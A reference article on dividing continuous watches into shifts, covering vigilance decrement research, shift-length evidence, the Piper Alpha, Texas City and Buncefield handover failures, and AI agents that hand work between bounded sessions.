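# Shift handover failures and the division of a continuous watch into bounded shifts

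## How a continuous watch is divided, and what the division costs

A continuous watch is a duty to notice and respond that has no natural end. Control-room operators keep one over a refinery, nurses and doctors over the patients on a ward, and air traffic controllers over a sector, the block of airspace that belongs to one position. Nobody can stay awake and attentive indefinitely, so organisations divide the watch into shifts, fixed periods when one person or crew is responsible for it. Between shifts, the outgoing watcher transfers information and responsibility to the incoming one in a handover. American writers call this a handoff or a turnover, and in air traffic control a position relief.

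People disagree about how handovers affect a watch. Some consider them necessary because a watcher's attention declines over time and someone fresh has to take over. Accident investigators have often found that the handover was the weak point because the incoming shift never learned something the outgoing shift knew, as on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Others hold that good procedure makes handovers reliable, or that a newcomer spots mistakes the last watcher had stopped seeing. The dispute now extends to AI agents, whose developers also run long jobs as a series of limited sessions, each taking over from the one before.

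A watch, unlike a task, has no finishing point. A fitter replacing a valve is finished when the pump runs again, but an air traffic controller's duty continues after the last aircraft leaves the sector because it covers whatever arrives next. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, accordingly allows air traffic facilities to post a continuing watch schedule "for an indefinite period of time".

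As a result, nobody can judge a watch by inspecting a finished product, since a quiet night may mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. A watch also has no natural stopping points. A long task can pause between steps, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises plants to fit maintenance work inside a single shift where they can. But the watch over the same plant changes hands at seven o'clock whatever is happening, and the incoming shift takes over any unfinished job.

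### Plants, control rooms and wards

Process plants usually choose between 8-hour shifts, with three changes of watch a day, and 12-hour shifts, with two. HSE compares them in *Managing shift work* (2006) and finds few differences in their effects on workers and no clear advantage for either. It still prefers eight hours where the work is monotonous or safety-critical or demands vigilance, because the risk of errors and accidents rises beyond that length. Workers tend to like 12-hour shifts, which leave them more days off.

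Twelve-hour shifts also change who hands over to whom. Often the same two people alternate, with one handing over the plant in the evening and taking it back from the other in the morning. In *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, a review that followed the 2005 explosion at an English oil depot, Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) say this improves continuity, and that crews on 12-hour shifts can finish more maintenance within a shift. They also warn that if one of the pair misunderstands the state of the plant, the misunderstanding can pass back and forth with no third person to question it. Staff on 12-hour shifts also have longer stretches off duty, so they need more time to catch up when they return.

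Air traffic control divides the watch into duty periods, and divides those into shorter turns handling traffic. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority limits a controller's duty period to 10 hours in most cases. Its rostering principles (CAA, 2021) also say that a controller should handle traffic for no more than two hours at a time, followed by breaks that total at least 30 minutes. The two-hour limit rises to four hours where traffic is light and sporadic, and falls to 90 minutes for some turns on early starts. At the ordinary limit, a ten-hour duty holds four turns, and a position that stays open round the clock changes hands at least 12 times a day. Wilkinson and Lardner give an interval of about an hour and a half between handovers, which would mean 16 a day. In the United States, the FAA caps operational work at 10 hours in a shift and requires at least 10 hours off before the next, but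 leaves the length of breaks to supervisors, who must keep them reasonable.

Hospitals have no single changeover of this kind. Nurses and doctors work to separate rotas, so a patient who stays for several days sees several of each, and a doctor on night duty may cover patients whom several colleagues admitted during the day. Hospital staff also tend to prefer long shifts. NHS Employers' *The health, safety and wellbeing of shift workers in healthcare environments* (2024), guidance for England's health service, mentions employees who condense their hours to fit around caring duties, and links badly managed shift patterns to errors and patient safety incidents. NHS Employers tells hospitals to limit night staff whose work involves special hazards or heavy strain to eight hours in any 24.

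### The three parts of a changeover

The conversation between the two watchers is only the middle of the process. HSE describes three parts:

- preparation, when outgoing staff work out what their successors need to know and bring logs and displays up to date;
- exchange, when the two sides communicate, ideally face to face, with the incoming side asking questions;
- cross-checking, when incoming staff test what they have heard against the state of the plant as they assume responsibility.

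Wilkinson and Lardner use "changeover" for the whole process and "handover" for the exchange alone, and complain that companies still fail to see how much the other two parts of the changeover matter. The distinction is useful because responsibility passes at an agreed moment, while understanding of a plant or a patient takes longer to build. Until the incoming watcher has checked the account against the displays, that understanding depends on what the outgoing watcher thought worth mentioning.

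All this takes time and usually requires some overlap, when both watchers are present. HSE recommends building a small overlap into the timetable so that handovers do not lengthen the shift. According to Wilkinson and Lardner, the exchange may last up to 30 minutes on 12-hour shifts, so a plant with two changes a day needs up to an hour of double staffing. A controller's position with 12 changes a day would need up to six hours at the same rate, so frequent relief is practical only if each handover is short.

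### Agents, episodes and relays

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, compares an AI agent on a long job to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a large language model using tools by itself in a loop. The model, a program that reads and produces text, issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Everything it takes into account must fit in its context window, a limited amount of text that fills up with instructions, results and the agent's own earlier output.

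When a job outgrows the context window, an agent can continue it by compaction, which replaces the agent's history with a shorter summary. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the model writes this summary, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping redundant output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. By 2026 Anthropic was offering developers automatic compaction as a built-in feature, documented in *Compaction*.

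The alternative is to stop and let another run take over. A bounded AI episode is one run of an agent that ends at a fixed limit on time, steps or text. A relay is a series of such episodes, each continuing the work of the one before. A handover note is the text that one episode leaves for the next, as distinct from the full record, which is the complete log of what the agent observed and did. Standing constraints are instructions that must survive every handover because they hold for the whole job, such as "delete nothing until I confirm".

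*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) treats compaction and relays as the same operation, in which an agent condenses what it has learned into a short text and a successor continues from that text instead of the experience itself. Liu's experiment compares a relay with a single agent that needs no handover. The single agent plays a small game with hidden rules eight times and keeps its whole history. In the relay, eight agents play once each, and each inherits a note of at most 300 characters.

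Agents working in successive sessions already do long jobs, but these tend to be tasks that can be finished. Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, over roughly 2,000 sessions (Mishra-Sharma, 2026, *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*). In Mishra-Sharma's own project, an agent wrote software to model the early universe and kept a file of finished work and failed approaches so that later sessions would not repeat them. The example settings give a session 48 hours of computer time and limit one kind of run to 20 rounds. The project could end once the software agreed with an existing program to within 0.1%, whereas an agent guarding a network against intruders has no such target.

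### A model of shift length

According to HSE, longer shifts improve communication because there are fewer handovers, but fatigue and the loss of familiarity over long rest periods may cancel the gain. The small model below expresses this central trade-off in symbols. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let "loss" stand for whatever the watch exists to prevent, say missed alarms. A fresh watcher loses nothing, and the rate of loss then grows by k for each hour on duty. After t hours the rate is kt, so over a shift of L hours the losses add up to kL²/2. Each shift also brings one handover, at a cost of h. Dividing the total by L gives the average loss per hour:

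kL/2 + h/L

Lengthening the shift raises kL/2 and lowers h/L. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at L = √(2h/k).

Suppose k = 0.02 and h = 0.16. Five hours into a shift, the watcher misses alarms at a rate of one every ten hours, and roughly one handover in six causes a missed alarm. The best shift length is then √(0.32/0.02) = √16 = 4 hours. If a better handover procedure cuts h to 0.04, the best length falls to 2 hours.

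| Shift length (hours) | Average loss per hour, h = 0.16 | Average loss per hour, h = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 12 | 0.133 | 0.123 |

Better handovers therefore favour shorter shifts. An organisation that improves its handovers but keeps four-hour shifts reduces the loss from 0.080 to 0.050. To reach 0.040, it must also shorten its shifts. Doubling or halving the best shift length adds a quarter to the loss, however, so a roster slightly off the optimum does little harm.

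The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of a handover from the length of a shift. If a roster is at its best length, then h = kL²/2. A controller's two-hour turn implies a handover cost of 2k. If shifts of 8 and 12 hours are equally good for a plant operator, the best length is about 9.8 hours and a handover costs 48k, or 24 times as much. These figures are not measurements, because commuting, pay and staff preferences also shape real rosters. But a plant operator's handover plausibly does cost more, since the operator passes on a whole site with jobs in progress, while a controller passes on one sector, much of it visible on the screen.

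If the watcher's performance does not decay, k is zero and the average loss is h/L, which keeps falling as the shift gets longer, so there is no reason to split the watch. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, so k may be above zero even for software agents.

If a new watcher catches more than the handover loses, h is negative. Both terms then fall as shifts get shorter, so the formula has no minimum and implies that a shorter shift is always better. This cannot be true of very short shifts, because the benefit of a fresh look must shrink as the time for it does. Someone who holds the watch for a minute has no time to understand it, let alone to find a predecessor's mistake.

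The model's strongest assumption is that every watcher starts fully recovered. HSE finds that risk is higher at night and rises over successive shifts, so people carry some of their decline from one shift into the next. The FAA does not assume full recovery either. In 2024 it agreed with the controllers' union to develop a policy on minimum rest breaks that would let controllers nap during them when staffing and workload allow. Its 2026 notice, *Relief Periods*, bans sleeping only in the areas where controllers handle aircraft, whereas the older rule banned it during any period of assigned duty. For an AI episode that begins with an empty context window, the assumption is nearly true, but the reset that clears the window also removes everything the agent had learned.

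h is also a constant in the model, although some handovers are much riskier than others. Wilkinson and Lardner list those that follow a long absence, happen during a plant upset or interrupt maintenance, and those between experienced and inexperienced staff. A longer shift probably also leaves more to explain, so h may grow with L. In addition, a handover does harm only once in the model. At Buncefield, by Wilkinson and Lardner's account, a misunderstanding about the pipelines and tanks persisted through more than one change of shift, and an error like that keeps doing harm every hour until somebody corrects it.

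## The case for relieving the watcher: how attention and alertness decline

People who favour frequent relief believe that a watcher's performance declines within minutes and that neither skill nor willpower prevents it. Their evidence begins with British aircrews in the Second World War, who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams, describes them as trained observers with every reason to do well.

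### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force took the problem to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who set out to find how long a radar operator should stay on watch. Shalev describes his test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A volunteer watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the volunteer had to report each skip.

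Mackworth had some volunteers watch for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Detection dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low for the rest of the watch, but the volunteers who took the break did as well in their second session as in their first. Mackworth concluded that nobody should do such work for more than 30 minutes at a stretch, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*.

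Two further groups watched for two hours with something else to attend to. One group listened for a telephone, which rang once, after an hour, with a message urging them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. The other group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals. This warning made no difference to their detection. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class the telephone call, like the rest break, as an interruption, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

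Later experiments found the same decline, now called the vigilance decrement, with sounds and with touch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. Klein and Feltmate describe similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, and caffeine reduced the decline in both. But dolphins, which can sleep with half the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for 120 hours. If the decline is this basic to how most animals work, an organisation cannot eliminate it through training and has to keep supplying fresh watchers.

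The formula kL/2 + h/L assumes that losses keep climbing throughout the shift, but the decline in attention levels off. If losses instead climb steadily for half an hour, reach 0.2 missed alarms an hour and stay there, replacing the watcher prevents 0.2 × ¼ = 0.05 missed alarms, the difference between a new watcher's first half-hour and another half-hour from the tired one. A handover that itself causes 0.16 missed alarms is then never worthwhile, but if it causes only 0.04, handovers are worthwhile and the best turn lasts about 27 minutes. These numbers are invented, but whenever losses climb steadily for half an hour and then level off, the best turn is either under half an hour or as long as possible.

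### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher may fail to perceive a signal, or may half-perceive it and decide not to report it. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two kinds of miss. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe every event as giving the watcher some evidence that it is a signal. Real signals give more evidence on average than ordinary events, but the amounts overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal.

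Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of real signals that the watcher reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of ordinary events that the watcher reports by mistake. The function z turns a share into a distance along the normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a watcher sees 100 signals and 100 ordinary events early in the watch, and the same again later.

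| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Later, if the watcher reports less | 69 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later, if the watcher sees less | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

Hits fall from 84 to 69 whether the watcher has become more cautious or less sensitive to signals, and only the false alarms distinguish the two causes. The difference matters for relief because a cautious watcher still has the information. A supervisor might recover it without replacing anyone by asking to hear about doubtful signals too, but this will not help if the watcher has lost sensitivity.

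Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers lose sensitivity or only adopt a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate report that in that year Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became stricter without losing sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity with a different clock test. Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard, and that otherwise the watcher only becomes stricter. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71, including in many kinds of task that did not meet Parasuraman's conditions.

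Critics replied that the calculation can mislead when false alarms are rare. If a watcher who makes one false alarm in 1,000 events grows stricter, the false alarm rate can barely fall. The hit rate still drops, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. For one group they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures, leaving out the other words, they found that the volunteers had become stricter but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the reasoning and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate think that Thomson's group neglected large parts of the literature.

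More recent studies plot how detection varies with signal strength, which lets researchers identify lapses, periods when the watcher is not attending at all and misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani first found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Another group applied the method to a larger dataset and found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. A 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, reports changes in the criterion, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

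The evidence has therefore moved towards the view that watchers mostly see as well as before, though Klein and Feltmate think it wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task. This weakens the case for relief less than it might seem to, because a supervisor can ask about signals the watcher found doubtful, but the watcher can't report signals that appeared while they were not looking.

### Why attention fades

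Theories of the vigilance decrement differ on what a tired watcher has lost, and therefore on what relief has to restore. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) review these theories in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

According to depletion theories, monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replace it. More demanding tasks and lost sleep both worsen the decline in attention, as these theories predict. If these theories are right, the outgoing watcher needs real rest, and watchers need relief sooner on a busy watch than on a quiet one.

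According to underload theories, attention declines because the work is monotonous. The watcher has too little to do, so their mind wanders. People report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and some perform better when they have a second task. If these theories are right, quiet watches are more dangerous than busy ones, and moving a watcher to a different job would help as much as rest. Making the job more varied might make relief unnecessary.

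In a third family of theories, watchers keep their capacity but put in less effort as time passes, because they weigh the dull task, often without noticing, against whatever else they could be thinking about. Relief would then be one of several remedies, since feedback or a good reason to care could also restore effort. Mackworth's telephone call fits this account well, because performance recovered without any rest.

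*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a later, more careful test of feedback. In one experiment, volunteers worked for 18 minutes in ten blocks, and some of them learned at intervals how they were doing. From the first block to the last, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Feedback prevented more than half of the decline, which is hard to explain by simple depletion. But it did not prevent the rest, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards improve performance only for a short burst, so a watcher's performance would still decline if an employer relied on encouragement alone.

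Lupiáñez and colleagues think no single theory explains all the results. Hancock has made a more radical objection, discussed by Hemmerich and colleagues, that the decrement may come from forcing people to sit through a vigil that somebody else designed. Unlike laboratory volunteers, who cannot choose when to pause and lose nothing by missing a signal, workers often have some control over their pace, and missing a signal can kill someone.

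### Baggage screeners and mammogram readers

European rules let airport security officers inspect X-ray images of baggage for up to 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a break or change tasks. An airport security expert cited in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) believes the limit came from vigilance experiments. It did not come from research on baggage screening. Airports can check whether the limit helps, because their software inserts images of weapons and other threats among the real bags and records which ones the screener catches.

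Meuter and Lacherez used such records in 2016 to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. As Buser and colleagues report, detection held steady when images came slowly. Above 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so screeners went from missing 6% of the threats to missing 13%. This is good evidence for relieving screeners at busy checkpoints at about the time the European rule requires.

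Buser and colleagues then tried longer sessions at an international airport for 18 weeks. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions: 22 who could work for up to 60 minutes and 19 who kept to the 20-minute rule. Over 2,376 sessions, the two groups caught 85.5% and 85.7% of the test images. Within the longer sessions, detection declined with time only when the workload was high, which was true of about 15% of images. The researchers suggest 30 to 40 minutes as a workable limit.

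The trial's design somewhat favours that conclusion. Screeners in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. People whose attention was fading could leave before it affected the results, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a roster forces everyone to stay for an hour. It also took place in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

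The decline appeared when there were many bags, although monotony should do most harm when there are few. Screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a hand search, while depleted screeners should slow down. Buser and colleagues conclude that screeners save effort by searching more quickly and rejecting fewer bags. They also found that differences between individuals accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload, date and hour of day combined, so an airport might gain more by choosing its screeners well than by relieving them sooner.

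Breast cancer screening provides the largest study and the strongest evidence against a universal decrement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed 360 experts in England reading the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Two experts read each woman's images independently, working at their own pace and taking breaks when they chose. Over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, they continued to find cancer at the same rate. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In one arm of the underlying trial, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both still sped up and recalled fewer women, so an easier second half of the batch cannot explain these changes.

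Breaks partly undid this improvement. After a pause of 20 minutes or more, the experts recalled more women again, and they recalled the most at the start of the working day. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the highest and lowest recall rates would mean 28,400 additional recalls. A rested watcher may simply be more suspicious, in which case relief increases false alarms without catching more disease. In Norway, however, where 148 radiologists read mammograms from 610,104 women, cancer detection also fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. Readers who were not over-cautious to begin with can miss more cancers as they become less willing to recall women.

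A mammogram reader decides a case every minute or so and controls when the next one appears, whereas a control-room operator waits for an event that may never come and cannot control its timing. The field studies closest to a continuous watch concern radar, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list only two. A brief wartime report found a decline after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. A later study, which mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data, found no decline among 16 operators. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite declines among drivers monitoring automated cars and in military surveillance. Relief within the hour is best supported where events are rare and the watcher cannot set the pace, or where events come so fast that the watcher starts to rush.

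### Hours instead of minutes

Limits on whole shifts, such as a refinery's change of crews every 8 or 12 hours, rest on fatigue, which builds up over hours and days, on the need for sleep, and on labour rules. The vigilance decrement does not explain them. If the decrement is complete within 35 minutes, ending a shift at the eighth hour instead of the twelfth does little to limit it. Even an air traffic controller's two-hour turn is four times as long as Mackworth would have allowed. The ten hours off that American controllers must have between shifts give them time to sleep but do not stop their attention from declining during a turn.

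On night shifts, the body clock also affects performance. Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 airport screeners. They compared night shifts (starting between midnight and 3 a.m.), early morning shifts (3 to 6 a.m.) and ordinary morning shifts (6 to 8 a.m.). Screeners caught about 95% of the inserted threats, with no significant difference between the shifts. The false alarm rate averaged 14%. Compared with ordinary morning shifts, it was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early morning shifts. Working speed also rose and fell with the body clock.

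Short turns may explain why night work seemed to have little effect on detection, since the screeners typically changed position after about 20 minutes. Many also worked two or three similar shifts in a row, which may have helped them adapt. Because screeners on all three shifts had short turns, the data cannot show how well someone would detect threats at 4 a.m. after two hours at the screen.

Most of the evidence on shift length comes from accidents and injuries. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, concluded that safety declines with hours on duty, over successive night shifts and between rest breaks. A later meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, found that risk rose exponentially after the ninth hour. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, object that these reviews drew largely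 on the same original studies, some of which had no statistical analysis or had never passed peer review.

Matre and colleagues set stricter conditions and kept 22 studies out of more than 10,000 records. They based their estimates on the studies with less risk of bias:

| Hours worked | Change in risk of incidents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 a day, against 8 or fewer | −7% | −28% to +19% |
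| More than 12 a day, against 8 or fewer | +24% | +11% to +40% |
| More than 55 a week, against shorter weeks | +24% | −2% to +57% |

They rate all three estimates as low-certainty. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and the 12-hour figure depends on three studies. When all eight studies on that comparison are included, the estimate is still 24%, but the interval runs from a 15% reduction to an 81% increase. The danger is clearer for very long shifts. Medical interns had 61% more needle-stick and similar injuries when they worked more than 20 hours than when they worked fewer than 12. After shifts of 24 hours or more, they were more than twice as likely to crash their cars.

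These estimates give only weak support to HSE's preference for eight-hour shifts on safety-critical work, but they do not refute it, because the group working more than eight hours includes people who stayed only a little longer. An average over the whole shift can also hide a steep rise near the end. If the 24% applies to each hour worked, and the first eight hours of a 12-hour shift are as safe as an ordinary day, then the risk in the last four must be about 72% higher. Most of the studies count injuries and crashes, so they can leave out lapses such as a tired operator missing an alarm without getting hurt.

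Folkard and Tucker warn against judging a shift by its length alone, since a long night with frequent breaks may be safer than a shorter one with few. A maintenance fitter can take a break by putting down the tools, but on a continuous watch somebody else has to take over, so each break requires a handover at its start and usually another at its end.

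## The case that the watch fails at the handover: Piper Alpha, Texas City and Buncefield

People who regard the handover as the weak point of a watch argue mainly from accident inquiries. Wilkinson and Lardner cite three industrial accidents in which they think the handover failed: the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and the explosions at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield oil depot in 2005.

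### Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha oil platform stood in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen and had produced oil since December 1976. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two crew members of a rescue boat. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry that sat for 180 days. The energy secretary presented Cullen's report to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

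The accident began with a pair of pumps that injected condensate into the oil going ashore, one running while the other stood by. Condensate was a liquid, mostly propane, that came out of the gas from the wells. On 6 July, pump B was running and pump A was out of service for work on the coupling to its motor. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, an account for chemical engineers, this work had not started by the evening.

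Each maintenance job needed a permit to work, a signed document that authorises the work and records what staff have isolated or removed. One permit covered pump A, and another covered its pressure relief valve, a safety device that opens if the pressure in the pipework gets too high. Sylvester-Evans (1990), a manager at the firm that investigated the causes for the Crown, explains in *Background* why there were two. The valve was the last on the platform still due for recertification, and the pump's shutdown gave the maintenance team a chance to recertify it.

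Fitters removed the valve early in the afternoon. They almost certainly covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate bolted over the end, but nobody tested whether it would hold pressure. The valve passed its inspection too late for them to refit it that day. Their supervisor suspended the permit until the morning and returned it to the control room, apparently while the shifts were changing over. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), which condenses Cullen's report, the supervisor did not tell the operators the status of the job.

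At the handover, the two shifts discussed the work on the pump. Nobody mentioned the relief valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log referred to it. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service and that its overhaul had not begun, so as far as they could tell, it was intact and merely switched off. They did not know that it had no relief valve and that only an untested plate closed the hole.

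The night shift was unlikely to discover the missing valve by other means. Suspended permits went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade instead of by location. Accounts differ on where the pump's own permit was. Macleod and Richardson say that suspended permits were kept in the safety office, but witnesses told the inquiry that a supervisor collected the pump permit from the control room that night. In either place, it would not have revealed the valve job, because the two permits did not refer to each other. The gap was also hard to see from the pump, because the valve belonged on the floor above, about 15 metres away.

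At about 21:45, pump B shut down automatically, and the operators could not restart it. Condensate was still collecting in the vessel that fed the pumps, so they cut back the gas compressors to slow the buildup. A production supervisor and the maintenance supervisor signed off the permit for pump A so that the pump could return to service. To start it, the crew only had to restore its electricity and reconnect the air supply that worked its valves. The valves were not locked, and no solid plate blocked the pipe.

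Cullen concluded that the crew probably started to bring pump A back into service, and that condensate escaped from the loose flange. A leak of as little as 30 kg over 30 seconds could have caused the explosion at about 22:00. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, he found that failings in the handover and permit system had left the operators unaware that the valve was missing.

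The restart is an inference, because the equipment ended up on the seabed and nobody who saw the gas cloud survived. Sylvester-Evans describes several rival explanations, one of which involves hydrates, ice-like solids that can form when gas and water mix under pressure. The platform injected methanol to prevent them, but for about four hours that afternoon and evening a leak had roughly halved the supply to one important valve. Hydrates might therefore have stopped pump B and then blocked the pipe beyond its relief valve, which failed when the operators tried to restart the pump. The Crown's lawyers thought this technically feasible but said the survivors' evidence pointed against it.

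If the hydrate theory were right, the valve missing from pump A would have played no part in the disaster, but two supervisors would still have approved returning a pump to service with a hole in its pipework. The evidence that the handover failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that this failure caused the explosion.

### The warning of September 1987

Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha, required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the work site and sign off each permit together. This procedure should have caught the problem, but sign-off came at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handovers. Maintenance staff got into the habit of signing the permit alone and leaving it in the control room or the safety office, and the lead operators did not go through suspended permits with their replacements. One employee told the inquiry, "It was a surprise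 when you found out some things which were going on."

On 7 September 1987, a contract rigger died in an accident on the platform. Macleod and Richardson say the accident exposed the inadequacy of both the permit system and the handover procedure. Occidental pleaded guilty in the court case that followed, but the Center for Chemical Process Safety reports no substantial improvement to the permit system. In 1988, a senior maintenance technician also went to the company's headquarters to raise concerns about permits. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen found that management took the lack of reported problems as a sign that all was well.

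If the platform changed crews twice a day, it went through about 600 shift changes in the ten months between the rigger's death and the explosion. The handover of 6 July is hard to dismiss as one crew's lapse, because the people involved were following the platform's usual practice, which had already contributed to a death.

### Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Crews were restarting a unit after maintenance, a job spread over two shifts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the start-up almost minute by minute.

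The unit included a 52-metre tower that separated a flammable liquid called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. During the night, the lead operator filled the bottom of the tower from a small control room close to the equipment. He did not use the written start-up procedure or record the steps he had completed. He then stopped and left the rest of the start-up to the day shift, with the pumps off and the tower's outlet valve closed. The procedure had no instructions for resuming a start-up, because it covered only one that ran without interruption.

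The lead operator left shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour early. He briefly told his supervisor what he had done, and also told the night board operator, who had been running two other units from the central control room. The logbook there contained one unclear line about the job: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, "raff" was raffinate, and to pack equipment meant to fill it. Elsewhere the Board quotes the entry as "Packed raff with raff".

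Shortly after 6 a.m., the day board operator took over from the night board operator. They spoke, but the night board operator had not filled the tower and could add few details to the log entry. A day supervisor knew the unit well and might have asked more questions, but he arrived at about 7:15, more than an hour late, and had no handover with anyone from the night shift.

The day shift did not learn from the handover how much of the unit already held liquid or which start-up steps the night shift had completed. The day board operator took the log entry to mean that only the tower contained raffinate, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers, piping and other equipment.

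The day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. For about three hours, raffinate flowed into the tower and little or none flowed out. The level gauge measured only the bottom 2.7 metres and was faulty, so its reading fell from 97% to 78% while the liquid rose to 48 metres. At 1:14 p.m. the liquid spilled out of the top of the tower, and six minutes later the vapour exploded.

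The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists the poor handover as one of two critical miscommunications that delayed the removal of liquid from the tower. The other occurred within the day shift, when a lead operator gave instructions by phone and radio about which storage tanks were full. He meant that the light raffinate should not go to its usual tank, but the board operator thought he meant the heavy raffinate and closed the outlet valve. The shift directors' meeting that morning had ended with the understanding that the unit would not start, but nobody told the operators.

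A better handover might not have prevented the explosion. The night shift left about 4 metres of liquid in the tower, and the other 44 metres came from liquid the day shift pumped in and from thermal expansion. The day board operator also knew that the valve was shut. A full account of the night's work could have made him wonder where all the new liquid was going, but his gauge would still have shown the level falling.

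The night shift did not know a more useful fact, which was that one of the tower's two high-level alarms had failed. The alarms should have sounded when the gauge reached 72% and 78%. The night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%, and only the 72% alarm sounded. Nobody noticed the failure, so nobody logged it. The next day, the board operator took the second alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had fallen. Even a careful conversation at 6 a.m. could not have passed on the failure, because the outgoing shift had missed it. The operators could have found the fault by comparing the readings with the alarms, but only if they had known when the second alarm was supposed to sound, and they did not.

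The crew were also exhausted. They worked 12-hour shifts without days off while the unit was out of service. The day board operator was on his 29th day in a row, the night lead operator on his 33rd and the day lead operator on his 37th. The Board estimates that the day board operator had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that time, and thinks fatigue helps to explain why the crew kept responding to the rising pressure in the tower without looking for its cause. The refinery risked losing information at two handovers a day, yet the operators who took over were not rested.

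### Buncefield

On Sunday 11 December 2005, an explosion at Buncefield, an oil depot north-west of London, injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The fire lasted five days. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales as the COMAH Competent Authority, published their explanation in *Buncefield*.

Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on the Saturday, ten minutes before the shifts changed. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, and the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank continued to fill. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the pipeline valves when the petrol got too high, but it failed because the people who installed and tested it had not understood that it needed a padlock to hold a lever in place. The tank overflowed at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after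 06:00.

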